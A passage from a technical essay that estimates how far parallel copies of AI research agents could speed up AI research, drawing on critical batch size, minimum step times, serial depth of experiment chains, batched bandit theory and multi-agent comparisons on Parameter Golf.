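| 2 | 5 years' progress in 1.5 | 3.3 | Less than from fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | More than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
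| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3; 10 years' in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 | 2 to 5 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 years' in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% |

These factors are much higher than the 1.1 for Zhou and colleagues' agents, partly because the interviewees were comparing the copies with human researchers, who spend far longer than an AI agent on writing code and analysing results. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could double the pace only if people spent at least half of each cycle on such work, and could raise it 20-fold only if they spent at least 95%. The highest estimates therefore make sense only if the copies also get more out of each experiment.

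The researchers disagreed most about that. One argued that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the copies might pick more of those. Their estimates of the gain from smaller experiments ranged from 5% to tenfold. Researcher 4 expected a larger speed-up over the first three years than over ten, perhaps because the easy improvements would run out, while Researcher 5 expected the reverse.

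Five interviews can show which limits some experienced researchers worry about, but they can't establish whether the true factor is closer to 2 or 20. Forethought found the interviewees through professional contacts, and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade. The interviewees made rough guesses about an imaginary company and stressed how uncertain they were. The interviews took place in March 2024, more than two years before the Dublin study appeared, so none of the five could draw on its record of an AI agent that spent ten weeks on research and was waiting for most of that time.

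## Critical batch size and the limit on speeding up one training run

Extra GPUs can shorten a training run only up to a point, because each update to the weights has to start from the weights the previous update produced.

### How one update works

To make an update, the software takes a batch of training examples and measures the model's loss on each. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Finally, it adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

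The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so the software has to compute it again after each update. A thousand machines therefore can't make a thousand successive updates at once, because each update after the first starts from the weights the previous one produced.

The machines can, however, measure one gradient more accurately by averaging over more examples. The true gradient is an average over all the text the examples come from, and a batch is only a sample of that text. In the language task, one batch might contain a lot of Zulu and the next very little, so their gradients would point in somewhat different directions. This sampling error is called gradient noise. If the examples are independent, making the batch 100 times as large cuts the variance of the gradient estimate to a hundredth, which cuts the typical error to a tenth.

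A more accurate gradient lets the software take a longer step without overshooting. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, estimated how much the loss falls in one well-chosen step with a batch of B examples:

fall in loss = (largest possible fall) / (1 + Bnoise / B)

The noise scale, Bnoise, is the batch size at which noise and signal in the gradient are about equally strong. At a hundredth of the noise scale, a step achieves about 1% of the largest possible fall in loss, and doubling the batch almost doubles that. At the noise scale, a step achieves 50%, and doubling the batch raises this to 67%. At ten times the noise scale, it achieves 91%, and doubling the batch adds only four points. The gradient is nearly exact by then, so progress per step is limited mainly by how far the weights can move before the slopes change.

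In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient from a single example divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Halving the length of the true gradient therefore quadruples the noise scale. Similarly, a researcher who wants to detect a gain half as large needs four times as many runs. Gradients usually shrink as a model improves, so larger batches become useful later in training. McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest efficient batch typically grew tenfold or more over a run.

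### The trade between steps and examples

Let S be the number of steps a run takes to reach a given loss, and E the number of examples it processes. Smin is the number of steps with an enormous batch, and Emin is the number of examples with a tiny one. By averaging the formula for one step over a whole run, McCandlish and colleagues obtained

(S / Smin − 1) × (E / Emin − 1) = 1

They define the critical batch size, Bcrit, as Emin / Smin. Since E is B times S, the relation can be rearranged as

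S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit / B)

E = Emin × (1 + B / Bcrit)

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of Bcrit | 6 × Smin | 1.2 × Emin |
| Bcrit | 2 × Smin | 2 × Emin |
| Ten times Bcrit | 1.1 × Smin | 11 × Emin |

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Making the batch ten times larger removes 45% of the steps but multiplies the number of examples, and therefore the compute, by 5.5. With the compute for one run at ten times the critical batch size, a laboratory could do nine runs at a fifth of the critical size, each taking about 5.5 times as many steps, so it again has to choose between more results and quicker rounds.

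McCandlish and colleagues call many of the assumptions behind their derivation unfounded, so the main support for the formulas is how well they fit real training runs. They trained models at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate (which sets the length of each step) for each. The tasks included classifying images, modelling language and playing games. The relation between steps and examples fitted most of the results very well. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten, but the critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small model that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for an agent playing the video game Dota 2.

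The critical batch also depends on what the developer measures. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) fitted the same kind of relation to models trained on records of users' actions. The critical batch was about 570 when judged by loss, but about a third of that when judged by how well the model ordered its top recommendations. A developer who chose 570 based on the loss but cared about the top recommendations would train at about three times the relevant critical batch and process about four times the minimum number of examples.

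### How the critical batch grows

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured the critical batch size for language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They first trained each model with a batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, using about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They then counted how many steps the same model needed to reach that run's final loss with other batch sizes, up to 16,384 sequences.

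With perfect scaling, doubling the batch would halve the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch as the largest one that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling predicts. This is stricter than the 2018 definition, under which a run at the critical batch processes twice the minimum number of examples. For the 1.2-billion-weight model, their fit gives a critical batch of about 2,530 sequences by their definition and about 11,100 by the older one.

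The last two columns below are calculated from their fitted curves. The fewest possible steps is the number the curve approaches as the batch size grows without limit.

| Weights | Training tokens | Critical batch (sequences) | Steps at critical batch | Fewest possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 745 | 5,100 | 1,300 |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 955 | 7,700 | 1,750 |
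| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 1,390 | 10,300 | 2,100 |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 1,890 | 12,800 | 2,500 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 2,530 | 21,000 | 3,900 |

Model size and data grow together in this table, so Zhang and colleagues also varied them one at a time. With the data fixed at 3.1 billion tokens, the critical batch grew as only the 0.087 power of model size, which means that a model eight times as large could use a batch about 20% larger. When they kept the model at 302 million weights and varied the training length from about a quarter to four times the usual amount, the critical batch grew much as it does in the table. They concluded that the amount of data drives nearly all of the growth, and fitted

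critical batch = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens in millions. (The paper's caption gives billions, but its forecasts only match millions.)

The number of steps is roughly the amount of data, D, divided by the batch size. If the batch size grows as D^0.47, the number of steps grows as D^0.53. With 100 times as much data, the critical batch is about 9 times larger and the run needs about 11 times as many steps. A developer who buys enough GPUs to keep the time per step constant would therefore wait about 11 times as long for the result, rather than 100 times. Adding even more GPUs could shorten the wait further, but would waste a growing share of their work.

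The 20% threshold is a convention, and the result doesn't depend on it much. Zhang and colleagues report exponents of 0.48 for a 10% threshold and 0.44 for 50%, which give 11 and 13 times as many steps. Extrapolation is a bigger concern, because a hundred times their largest dataset would be about 2.5 trillion tokens, well outside the range they tested.

### Later checks

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula for loss in which model size, batch size and number of steps each contribute a separate term. The fit used 246 combinations of these three quantities from another team's training runs. It reproduced Zhang and colleagues' finding that the critical batch size changes with the amount of data and hardly at all with model size. This only partly confirms the finding, because the formula assumes that model size doesn't alter the effect of batch size or steps.

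Much of the later work measures the optimal batch size rather than the critical batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of data, from the critical batch size, which describes the tradeoff between training time and efficiency. In the 2018 formulas, a batch of one example is the most data-efficient, but in practice very small batches often do worse than moderate ones.

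Schaipp found that the optimal batch size grows as the 0.57 power of the amount of data. The earlier estimates he lists include 0.38, from *Power Lines* (2025), and 0.69, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With 100 times the data, a developer who always used the optimal batch size would need about 17 times as many steps under the lowest exponent and about 4 times as many under the highest. All of the estimates imply that the chain of steps lengthens as data grows. Schaipp also found that the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of the computing power span roughly a factor of four.

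The size of the critical batch may be less settled than how it grows with data. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. For that much data, Zhang and colleagues' formula puts the critical batch at about 900,000 tokens. But the best loss with the 2-million-token batch was within 0.004 of the best losses with smaller batches, and all the batches tested appeared to be below the critical size. By a standard formula for how loss falls with data, a difference of 0.004 corresponds to about 2% more text, far less than Zhang and colleagues' 20% threshold. The two teams used different training methods, which may explain why their results differ. If so, a better method could shorten the chain for a given amount of data.

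### The minimum time for one step

Each step also takes a minimum time, however many GPUs share the work. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. The software then works back through the layers to compute the gradient.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modelled a network in which each layer performs two large multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. The minimum time for a step is then

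4 × (number of layers) × (delay per multiplication)

They assume a delay of 9 microseconds, which covers starting the multiplication on a GPU and passing data between chips. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per weight, the largest possible three-month run uses about 2 × 10^31 arithmetic operations, roughly 100,000 times as many as the largest run when they wrote.

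Adding GPUs becomes less efficient well before that limit. When a developer spreads a run over more GPUs, each one does less arithmetic but still has to exchange gradients and intermediate results with the others, so it spends more of its time waiting for data. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of three-month runs on H100s, runs larger than about 2 × 10^28 operations had an efficiency below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Beyond that point, extra GPUs still shorten the run, but by less and less, until at the final limit they don't shorten it at all.

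These limits are rough. The calculation ignores hardware failures and assumes the network's links and chips work at constant speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also stress that their results depend on the square of several uncertain quantities, so cutting the delay tenfold, for example, would raise the final limit a hundredfold.

The growth rate of the critical batch size matters even more. Their main estimate assumes that it grows as the one-sixth (0.17) power of training computation. If it grew as the 0.33 power, as DeepSeek's work suggests, the point where efficiency falls would move from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 operations. Zhang and colleagues' exponent is 0.47 in data. When data and model size grow in proportion, computation grows as the square of the data, so their exponent is about 0.24 in computation, which lies between the two assumptions.

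Most experiments by automated researchers are far too small to reach this floor. Zhang and colleagues' largest model has 24 layers, which gives a minimum of about 0.9 milliseconds per step, or 18 seconds for all 21,000 steps at the critical batch. One H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 55 hours to do the arithmetic in that run. Finishing in 18 seconds would take about 11,000 H100s, with four or five of them sharing each sequence, and they would spend most of their time moving data. In practice, the cost of GPUs and the traffic between them would limit the speedup long before the floor did. A laboratory could still shorten such an experiment a lot by running fewer others at the same time.

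### Many actors and one learner

In reinforcement learning, developers split the work between actors and a learner. The actors are copies of the model that attempt the tasks, and the learner uses the scored attempts to update the weights. The actors then receive the new weights and try again.

Researchers developed this approach for game-playing systems. In A3C, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, several workers each played their own copy of a game, computed gradients and applied them to a shared set of weights without waiting for each other. In DeepMind's IMPALA, from 2018, a central learner made the updates, and the actors only played and sent back their experience. OpenAI Five, a team of Dota 2 agents, was trained on a much larger scale. McCandlish and colleagues describe Dota training with tens of thousands of games running in parallel and batches of more than a million time steps.

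Adding actors speeds up learning in two ways. First, they fill a batch of a given size sooner, although a batch of complete attempts always takes at least as long as one attempt. Second, they can fill a larger batch, which makes each update more accurate. The critical batch size limits this second gain. If the actors together supply one critical batch per update, each update makes half of the largest possible progress. Ten times as many actors, supplying ten times the data in the same period, raise that to 91%, so learning is only 1.8 times as fast.

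McCandlish and colleagues tested the relation on seven Atari games, using a method closely related to A3C. The results generally agreed with the formula, although some games departed from it at very small batch sizes. The results were also noisy because the team didn't average over several seeds. For Dota with five players a side, the team measured a noise scale of at least 10 million observations, but lacked the computing power to measure the tradeoff between training steps and data. The noise scale was lower for a simplified one-on-one game, and they suspect this is because players meet fewer kinds of situations.

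They also expected more noise in tasks that are long or rarely give a reward. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 100 attempts usually contains no success to learn from, while a batch of 5,000 almost always does. A language model that works for hours before receiving a single score may benefit from very many actors.

Long attempts cause a different problem because they vary in length. Suppose attempts take between 5 and 60 minutes. If the learner waits for all of them, as Fu and colleagues say current software often does, each update takes an hour and many GPUs sit idle. If it updates every five minutes with whatever has arrived, the longest attempts come from a model that is 12 updates out of date.

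Such stale data shows how well the old model's choices worked, but the new model might choose differently. The learner can partly correct for this by giving more weight to choices that the new model is more likely to make than the old one was. If the old model took an action 10% of the time and the new one would take it 20% of the time, that action counts double. The correction becomes very noisy when the two models differ a lot, so IMPALA caps the weights, which reduces the noise but leaves some error. Adding actors doesn't help, because if the learner can't keep up with them, their experience waits in a queue and gets even older.

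### Batches and research fleets

If all the research copies choose their experiments at the start of a round, they base their choices on the same beliefs, just as every example in a batch contributes a gradient at the same weights. Having more copies repeat an experiment averages out the noise, but the copies still have to revise their beliefs before they can ask a better question.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that scored badly because its training had stopped after 15 minutes. A thousand copies could have repeated the run with a thousand seeds and measured the low score very precisely, but they would still have been testing an undertrained model.

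The comparison also suggests that repeating experiments becomes more useful later in a project. Early on, when one change can add 20 points, a single run may be enough to show whether the change helps. Later gains are small compared with the noise, so more copies can usefully repeat each experiment, just as larger batches help late in training.

But copies can try later experiments early, because a researcher can often guess what the next few might be, whereas every example in a batch has to use the current weights because nobody knows the later ones. In the half-trained case, one copy could have repeated the run while another trained for longer and a third tried a larger model, and the useful result would have arrived in the first round. If a project needs two decisions with ten options each, 100 copies can try every combination at once. Six such decisions would take a million copies, and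 the method doesn't work at all if nobody can list the options until an earlier result suggests them.

One result can also lead a researcher to abandon a whole explanation, whereas a training step must keep its change to the weights small because the gradient is accurate only near their current values. The formulas for steps and examples therefore can't predict how many rounds of experiments a fleet of researchers needs. That depends on how often they need to see the last result before they can think of the next useful experiment.

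## How far one experiment depends on the last

A graph can show how many rounds a project needs. Each point is an experiment, and an arrow runs from experiment A to experiment B if the researcher could not sensibly have chosen B before seeing A's result. The project's serial depth is the number of experiments on the longest chain of arrows.

Suppose the language task takes four experiments. The first gives every language an equal share. Its loss on Zulu is poor, so the second uses less Zulu. The third removes the spam from the German, which anyone could have suggested at the start. The fourth combines the better Zulu share with the cleaner German, so it needs the results of both the second and the third. The longest chain runs from the first experiment through the second to the fourth, so the depth is three. Another copy could run the third experiment alongside the first, but the project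 would still take at least three rounds, however many copies worked on it, unless they guessed at results.

Computer scientists draw programs in the same way. Course notes from the University of Washington use arrows to show which pieces of work rely on the results of others, and Princeton University's *parallel schedules* defines a computation's span, or critical path, as the length of the longest path through its graph. A program has to follow the arrows, because a computer can't add two numbers until it has both. But a copy doing research can always run experiment B before it has the result of experiment A, so an arrow from A to B only means that B would have been a poor choice without that result.

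The way a research agent works can also add depth to its projects. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent makes one edit at a time to a training program, tests it, and undoes it if the score has not improved. Each edit starts from the version kept after the previous test, so the graph is a single chain. The AI Scientist, the system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), works in four stages: a feasibility check, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components matter. It runs many experiments in parallel within a stage, but the next stage starts from the most promising one, so a project that goes through all four stages has a depth of at least four.

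### Work, depth and slots

Let W be the total running time of all the experiments, D the running time of the longest chain, and p the number of slots, meaning experiments that can run at once. Then

time ≥ the larger of W/p and D

The first limit holds because p slots can do at most p hours of work in an hour. The second holds because the experiments in a chain have to run one after another.

A project of 1,000 ten-hour experiments has a total experiment time, W, of 10,000 hours. If the experiments are all independent, they take 100 hours on 100 slots. If the longest chain of dependent experiments contains 40 of them, the chain's duration, D, is 400 hours, and the project takes at least that long.

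| Slots | Hours if all experiments are independent | Minimum hours if the longest chain has 40 links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 400 |

The minimum project time stops falling at W/D slots, which is 25 here. A simple schedule, in which the software starts a waiting experiment whenever a slot is free, can get fairly close to that minimum. The project then takes at most D + (W − D)/p, or 496 hours on 100 slots.

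Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that eight GPUs gave their agent about eight times the experimental throughput and cut days of sequential exploration to hours. That throughput lets a project finish eight times sooner only if its total work is at least eight times as long as its longest chain of dependent experiments.

In some real projects, each experiment takes many hours. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran more than 60 iterations of 9 to 19 hours each. If every iteration had to wait for the one before, 60 would take between 23 and 48 days, however many machines were available. The agent wasted about 18% of its iterations, so avoiding that waste would shorten the total by four to nine days.

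### Searching a million ordered options

The number of rounds needed to search through ordered options has an exact formula. Suppose training fails when the learning rate is too high, and a researcher wants to find the highest safe setting among a million. Each test shows whether the limit lies above or below the setting tested. Testing the middle of the remaining range halves the candidates, so 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million settings to one.

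With nine parallel tests per round, the researcher can divide the range into ten equal segments and keep the one that contains the limit. Six rounds are enough, because 10 to the sixth power is a million. With 999 tests per round, the researcher can divide the range into a thousand segments, and two rounds are enough. The last column assumes that each test takes ten hours.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Hours |
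|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 30 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 20 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 10 |

Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, gives the general formula. With n ordered entries and p tests per round, the number of rounds is

log(n + 1) / log(p + 1)

rounded up, and no method that tests p entries at a time can guarantee fewer. (A list of n entries leaves n + 1 places where the answer could be, so a million possible answers means n + 1 is a million.) Halving the number of rounds takes roughly the square of the number of tests per round. Going from 1 test to 999 makes the search ten times as fast but uses 100 times as many tests.

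If the options had no order and only one of them worked, each test would rule out just one option. A lone agent might need 999,999 rounds, while 999 copies would need 1,001, so the copies would be 999 times as fast. When the options are ordered, a lone agent can rule out half of the remaining options with each result, so extra copies speed up the search much less.

The formula assumes that tests have no noise. A run near the limit might fail with one seed and succeed with another, so each setting would need repeats, though these could run in the same round. The formula also assumes that every copy immediately learns which segment is left. Snir showed that if only one processor at a time can read the same piece of shared memory, coordination time cancels the gain from parallel tests. That matters for computer operations that take nanoseconds, but reading a one-line message takes almost no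 time compared with a ten-hour experiment.

### When a few rounds are enough

In some problems, a few large rounds of experiments work nearly as well as thousands of small ones. Much of the theory concerns bandits, problems in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

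*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies the choice between two options, motivated by clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and see one group's results before designing the next trial. The method splits each batch of patients equally between two treatments until a statistical test shows that one is better, and everyone afterwards gets that treatment. If no test has shown a difference before the last batch, that whole batch gets the treatment with the higher average result so far, because nobody will use what the last batch reveals.

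With T patients and M batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

The exponent is 1 with one batch, 2/3 with two and 4/7 with three. With more batches it approaches 1/2, the best possible with a decision after every patient. The table applies these exponents to a million patients, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
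| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One per patient | 1,000 |

The batches have to grow quickly, so that few people receive the worse treatment while the doctors know little. With three batches, the first should contain about 2,700 patients and the second about 136,000. About log log T batches are enough for T patients, which is four or five for a million. Perchet and colleagues' methods also did well with very few batches in simulations, some of which used data from a real trial.

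Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any fixed number of options. Their method tests all remaining options equally often, drops those that are clearly behind and repeats. They proved that log log T batches are necessary as well as sufficient for the best worst-case rate, and that choosing batch sizes as results come in is essentially no better than fixing them in advance.

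When one option is clearly better, a decision-maker who can react after every trial loses much less than in the worst case. Matching that smaller loss takes more rounds. Gao and colleagues estimate about log T rounds for T trials, or roughly 14 for a million trials.

Both papers assume that the rewards of each option come independently from a fixed distribution and that T is known in advance. Relaxing the second assumption makes little difference. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, describe a method that doesn't need to know T and still uses at most about log T batches.

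For research, the important assumption is that all the options are known at the start, so results can rule options out but never suggest new ones. A choice among ten known ways of filtering the German text would fit this assumption. Regret also counts every trial of a worse option as a loss, which makes sense when the options are treatments for patients. A laboratory that tests a poor filter loses only some GPU time, so it may prefer to test all ten thoroughly in one round.

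### Tuning with late results

Researchers often have too many possible settings to test them all. Bayesian optimisation deals with this by assuming that similar settings give similar scores. It commonly uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of each untested setting, with a margin of uncertainty, from the results so far. One standard rule is to test the setting with the highest plausible score, which is the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty.

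If several copies use this rule in parallel, they will all pick the same setting until a result comes back. *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) offers a way around this. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements are but not on what they show. The software can therefore reduce the uncertainty around a setting as soon as a test starts there, which steers the next copy elsewhere. It also has to widen all its margins a little, because the reduced uncertainty assumes information from results that haven't come back yet.

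Desautels and colleagues proved that, with their method, running experiments in batches raises regret by only a constant factor compared with running the same number one at a time. The same guarantee covers results that arrive late. It holds only if the score varies smoothly and the model correctly describes how, and the batch size can grow only very slowly with the total number of experiments. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (2021) presents a later method that allows very large batches, with the number of batches growing only as log log T, where T is the total number of experiments.

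Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) used a simpler rule in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*. Each time a worker is free, the software draws a random curve that fits the results so far and tests the setting where that curve is highest. The draws differ, so the workers spread out over different settings without extra instructions. They proved that, up to constant factors, n experiments spread over M workers are almost as good as n experiments in sequence. The proof requires the number of initial experiments to grow slightly faster than the number of workers, but the software can plan these experiments in advance, so they can all run in parallel.

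Kandasamy and colleagues also compared two ways of scheduling the work. Synchronous workers wait for the slowest to finish before starting the next round, while asynchronous workers each start a new experiment as soon as they finish one, without waiting for the others' results. Asynchronous scheduling chooses each experiment with slightly less information but completes more experiments in the same time. If experiment times follow an exponential distribution, in which a few experiments take much longer than average, a synchronous round of 100 parallel experiments lasts about 5.2 times as long as the average experiment.

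In a test on CIFAR-10, the team had four GPUs and two hours to choose the layer sizes of a small image classifier. Each training run took about 4 to 16 minutes. Over nine repeats, the asynchronous version completed 80 to 88 runs, and the models it chose reached about 80% accuracy after full training. The synchronous version completed 56 to 68 runs and reached 77%. Workers that chose settings at random completed the most runs, 93 to 105, but reached only 76%, so using earlier results to choose the next run improved accuracy more than doing extra runs. A test on four GPUs is weak evidence of what thousands of copies could do, although in simulations the asynchronous version's advantage over other methods grew with the number of workers.

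### When parallel queries do not help

*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) describes a problem where extra copies are almost useless. The task is to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with n dimensions, which may have sharp creases. Each query gives the function's height at one point. In every round the searcher can make a huge number of queries, provided the number grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

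They proved that for fewer than about n^(1/3) rounds (ignoring a logarithmic factor), no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds. A standard method already achieves this rate with one query per round, where each query returns the slope as well as the height. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds, with or without the extra queries.

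The proof builds a function that reveals its secrets one at a time. It divides the n coordinates into r + 1 blocks and gives each block a hidden pattern of pluses and minuses. For a point x, the height is proportional to

the largest, over all blocks i, of (xᵢ · yᵢ − 2iε)

Here xᵢ · yᵢ measures how well block i of the point matches the hidden pattern yᵢ, and ε is a small number. A blind guess matches about half of a long pattern, so its score is almost certainly between −ε and ε. The penalty 2iε grows with i, so until the searcher knows the first pattern, the first block has the largest value and hides the others. Once the searcher knows that pattern, they can choose a point that lowers the first block's value and exposes the second block, and so on. After r rounds the last pattern is still unknown. More guesses don't help, because the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with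 block length.

The theorem covers the worst-case function in many dimensions, when the searcher knows only that the function is convex and not too steep. Parallel queries do help when there are few dimensions, or when the function is a sum of many parts that different machines can measure at once, as in a batch of training examples. Balkanski and Singer describe their contribution as limited because Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994, which they learned of only after writing theirs.

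By contrast, parallel work helps enormously when someone has to choose a limited number of items from n candidates and each item adds less value the more of the others are already in the set. The best known methods once took a number of sequential rounds proportional to n, but newer ones take a number proportional to log n. For a million items, that reduces the number of rounds from a million to about 14, ignoring constant factors.

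### Sweeps, ablations, bugs and discoveries

A hyperparameter sweep tests different values of settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. Five values of each make 25 runs, and the researcher can list them all beforehand, so the depth is one. If the researcher then tests finer steps around the best result, the depth is two or three. The guarantees for bandits and Bayesian optimisation apply best to sweeps, because the options are known and neighbouring settings usually give similar scores.

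An ablation table shows how much each component of a finished method contributes, by removing the components one at a time. A method with ten components needs 11 runs, counting the complete version, and they can all happen at once. If the laboratory suspects that some components only work together, it can also test all 1,024 combinations at once. But none of these runs can start until somebody has found a method worth analyzing.

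Debugging can work like the search through ordered options. If one of 1,000 successive changes to the code broke the training program, one copy can find it in ten rounds by repeatedly testing the middle version of those remaining, and nine copies can find it in three by testing nine versions at a time. This works if only one change caused the failure and each test gives a clear answer.

But one bug can hide another, much as one block hides the next in Balkanski and Singer's function. If training crashes for lack of memory, nobody sees that the scoring script, which runs afterwards, is also broken. Another copy could run the scoring script on an old checkpoint and find the second bug straight away. Finding bugs one after another also often takes little time, because many show up within minutes. The agent in *Deep Researcher Agent* must do a dry run before it launches any GPU training.

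Other experiments answer questions that arise only from earlier results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had no reason to check whether the model's reasoning was switched on until a failure rate suddenly dropped. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, systematic experiments showed that a trade-off between coherence and density was fundamental and that tuning could not remove it. Until a team has that result, it is sensible to keep tuning rather than look for a different design. The team can do the tuning runs in parallel, but the search for a new design comes after them.

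A project often combines these patterns, running many experiments in parallel in each round, with only a few important dependencies between rounds. *Deep Researcher Agent* claims that a researcher may go through the cycle of design, training and analysis hundreds of times before submitting a paper. Two hundred ten-hour cycles would take 12 weeks if each depended on the last. If most were parts of sweeps and ablations that could run in parallel, and only 20 had to run in sequence, the work would take at least a little over eight days.

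### Whether depth belongs to the problem

Whether one experiment has to wait for another depends partly on what the researcher knows. The repeat with a new seed that overturned Kirouane and Petrocheilos's conclusions needed none of their earlier results. A researcher who already suspected the noise would have run it in the first week, so the chain of experiments was long because of what they believed at the time.

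*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives an example outside AI. To speed up a robot factory, engineers have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Hiring more engineers doesn't remove the need for these rounds, but an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell counts such a simulator as "parallelization technology", and he doesn't think today's limits on parallelization are necessarily physical.

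Theory can also shorten a chain of experiments. If a formula narrows the million learning rates to a thousand, a single agent needs 10 rounds instead of 20, and 999 copies need one instead of two. But false confidence can lead an agent to skip an experiment that later ones should depend on. The agent in the Dublin study kept a setting that had worked on small runs and didn't check it at the larger scale until a person told it to.

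A researcher who can predict results can also start later experiments early. Suppose each experiment in a sequence has a 90% chance of turning out as expected, and ten copies run the next ten experiments at once, each assuming the earlier ones will turn out as expected. The first experiment is always useful, the second is useful 90% of the time, and the third 81%. On average, about 6.5 of the ten are useful. If the predictions are right only half the time, about two are. However, a yes-or-no result that is 90% predictable yields at most 0.47 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an even chance, so the most informative results are the hardest to predict.

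Researchers also cannot avoid this dependence by running every possible experiment in advance. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion weights, each with only two possible values. There are 2 to the power of 10 trillion such models, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to leave out nearly all the options, and earlier results are often the only guide to which ones.

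A record of a project's experiments can give only an upper limit on the depth the project needed. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system called RSI-Master that keeps its experiments and evidence in a permanent graph, which could show which results an agent had seen before each choice. The longest chain in such a graph may overstate the depth needed, because the agent might have made some of the same choices without waiting for earlier results.

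## What more research agents add when they work side by side

Several teams have compared a single AI agent with a group of agents on the same research problem. These comparisons show how much faster a group gets results, and how much the extra results improve the research.

### One agent and ten on Parameter Golf

Ning and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, on Parameter Golf, whose leaderboard measures a model's loss in bits per byte of text. Every set-up ran 200 trials, starting from the same public training program, which had a loss of 1.0810.

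Ning and colleagues compared four set-ups. In the first, a single agent worked on the whole program. In the second, ten agents worked on it at once with identical instructions. In the third, ten specialists each worked on one part of the program, such as the model's architecture or the optimizer (the routine that adjusts the weights). In these three set-ups, agents could read a shared record of earlier trials, which listed each edit, its score and the reason for any failure. In the fourth, the ten specialists saw only the best program so far and its score.

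| Set-up | Trials per hour | Hours for 200 trials | Lowest loss | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.26 | 88 | 1.0754 | 14 |
| Ten identical agents | 16.79 | 12 | 1.0745 | 10 |
| Ten specialists | 18.15 | 11 | 1.0731 | 16 |
| Ten specialists, no shared record | not given | not given | 1.0774 | 3 |

Parallel efficiency is the throughput of N agents divided by N times the throughput of one. It was 18.15 / (10 × 2.26), or 0.80, for the specialists and 0.74 for the identical agents. Each specialist took about 33 minutes per trial, compared with 26.5 for one agent working alone, because the agents competed for the same GPUs, waited in the same queue and took turns writing to the record.

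The specialists lowered the loss by 0.0079 and the lone agent by 0.0056. In 11 hours, with 33-minute trials, the specialists could run only about 20 successive experiments, each building on the last, while the lone agent could run 200. If progress on Parameter Golf depended on long chains of experiments, the lone agent should have had a large advantage.

But the lone agent wasted 32 of its 200 trials on variations of one edit that crashed before training began. Crashed trials still count towards throughput, so trials per hour can overstate how much an agent is learning.

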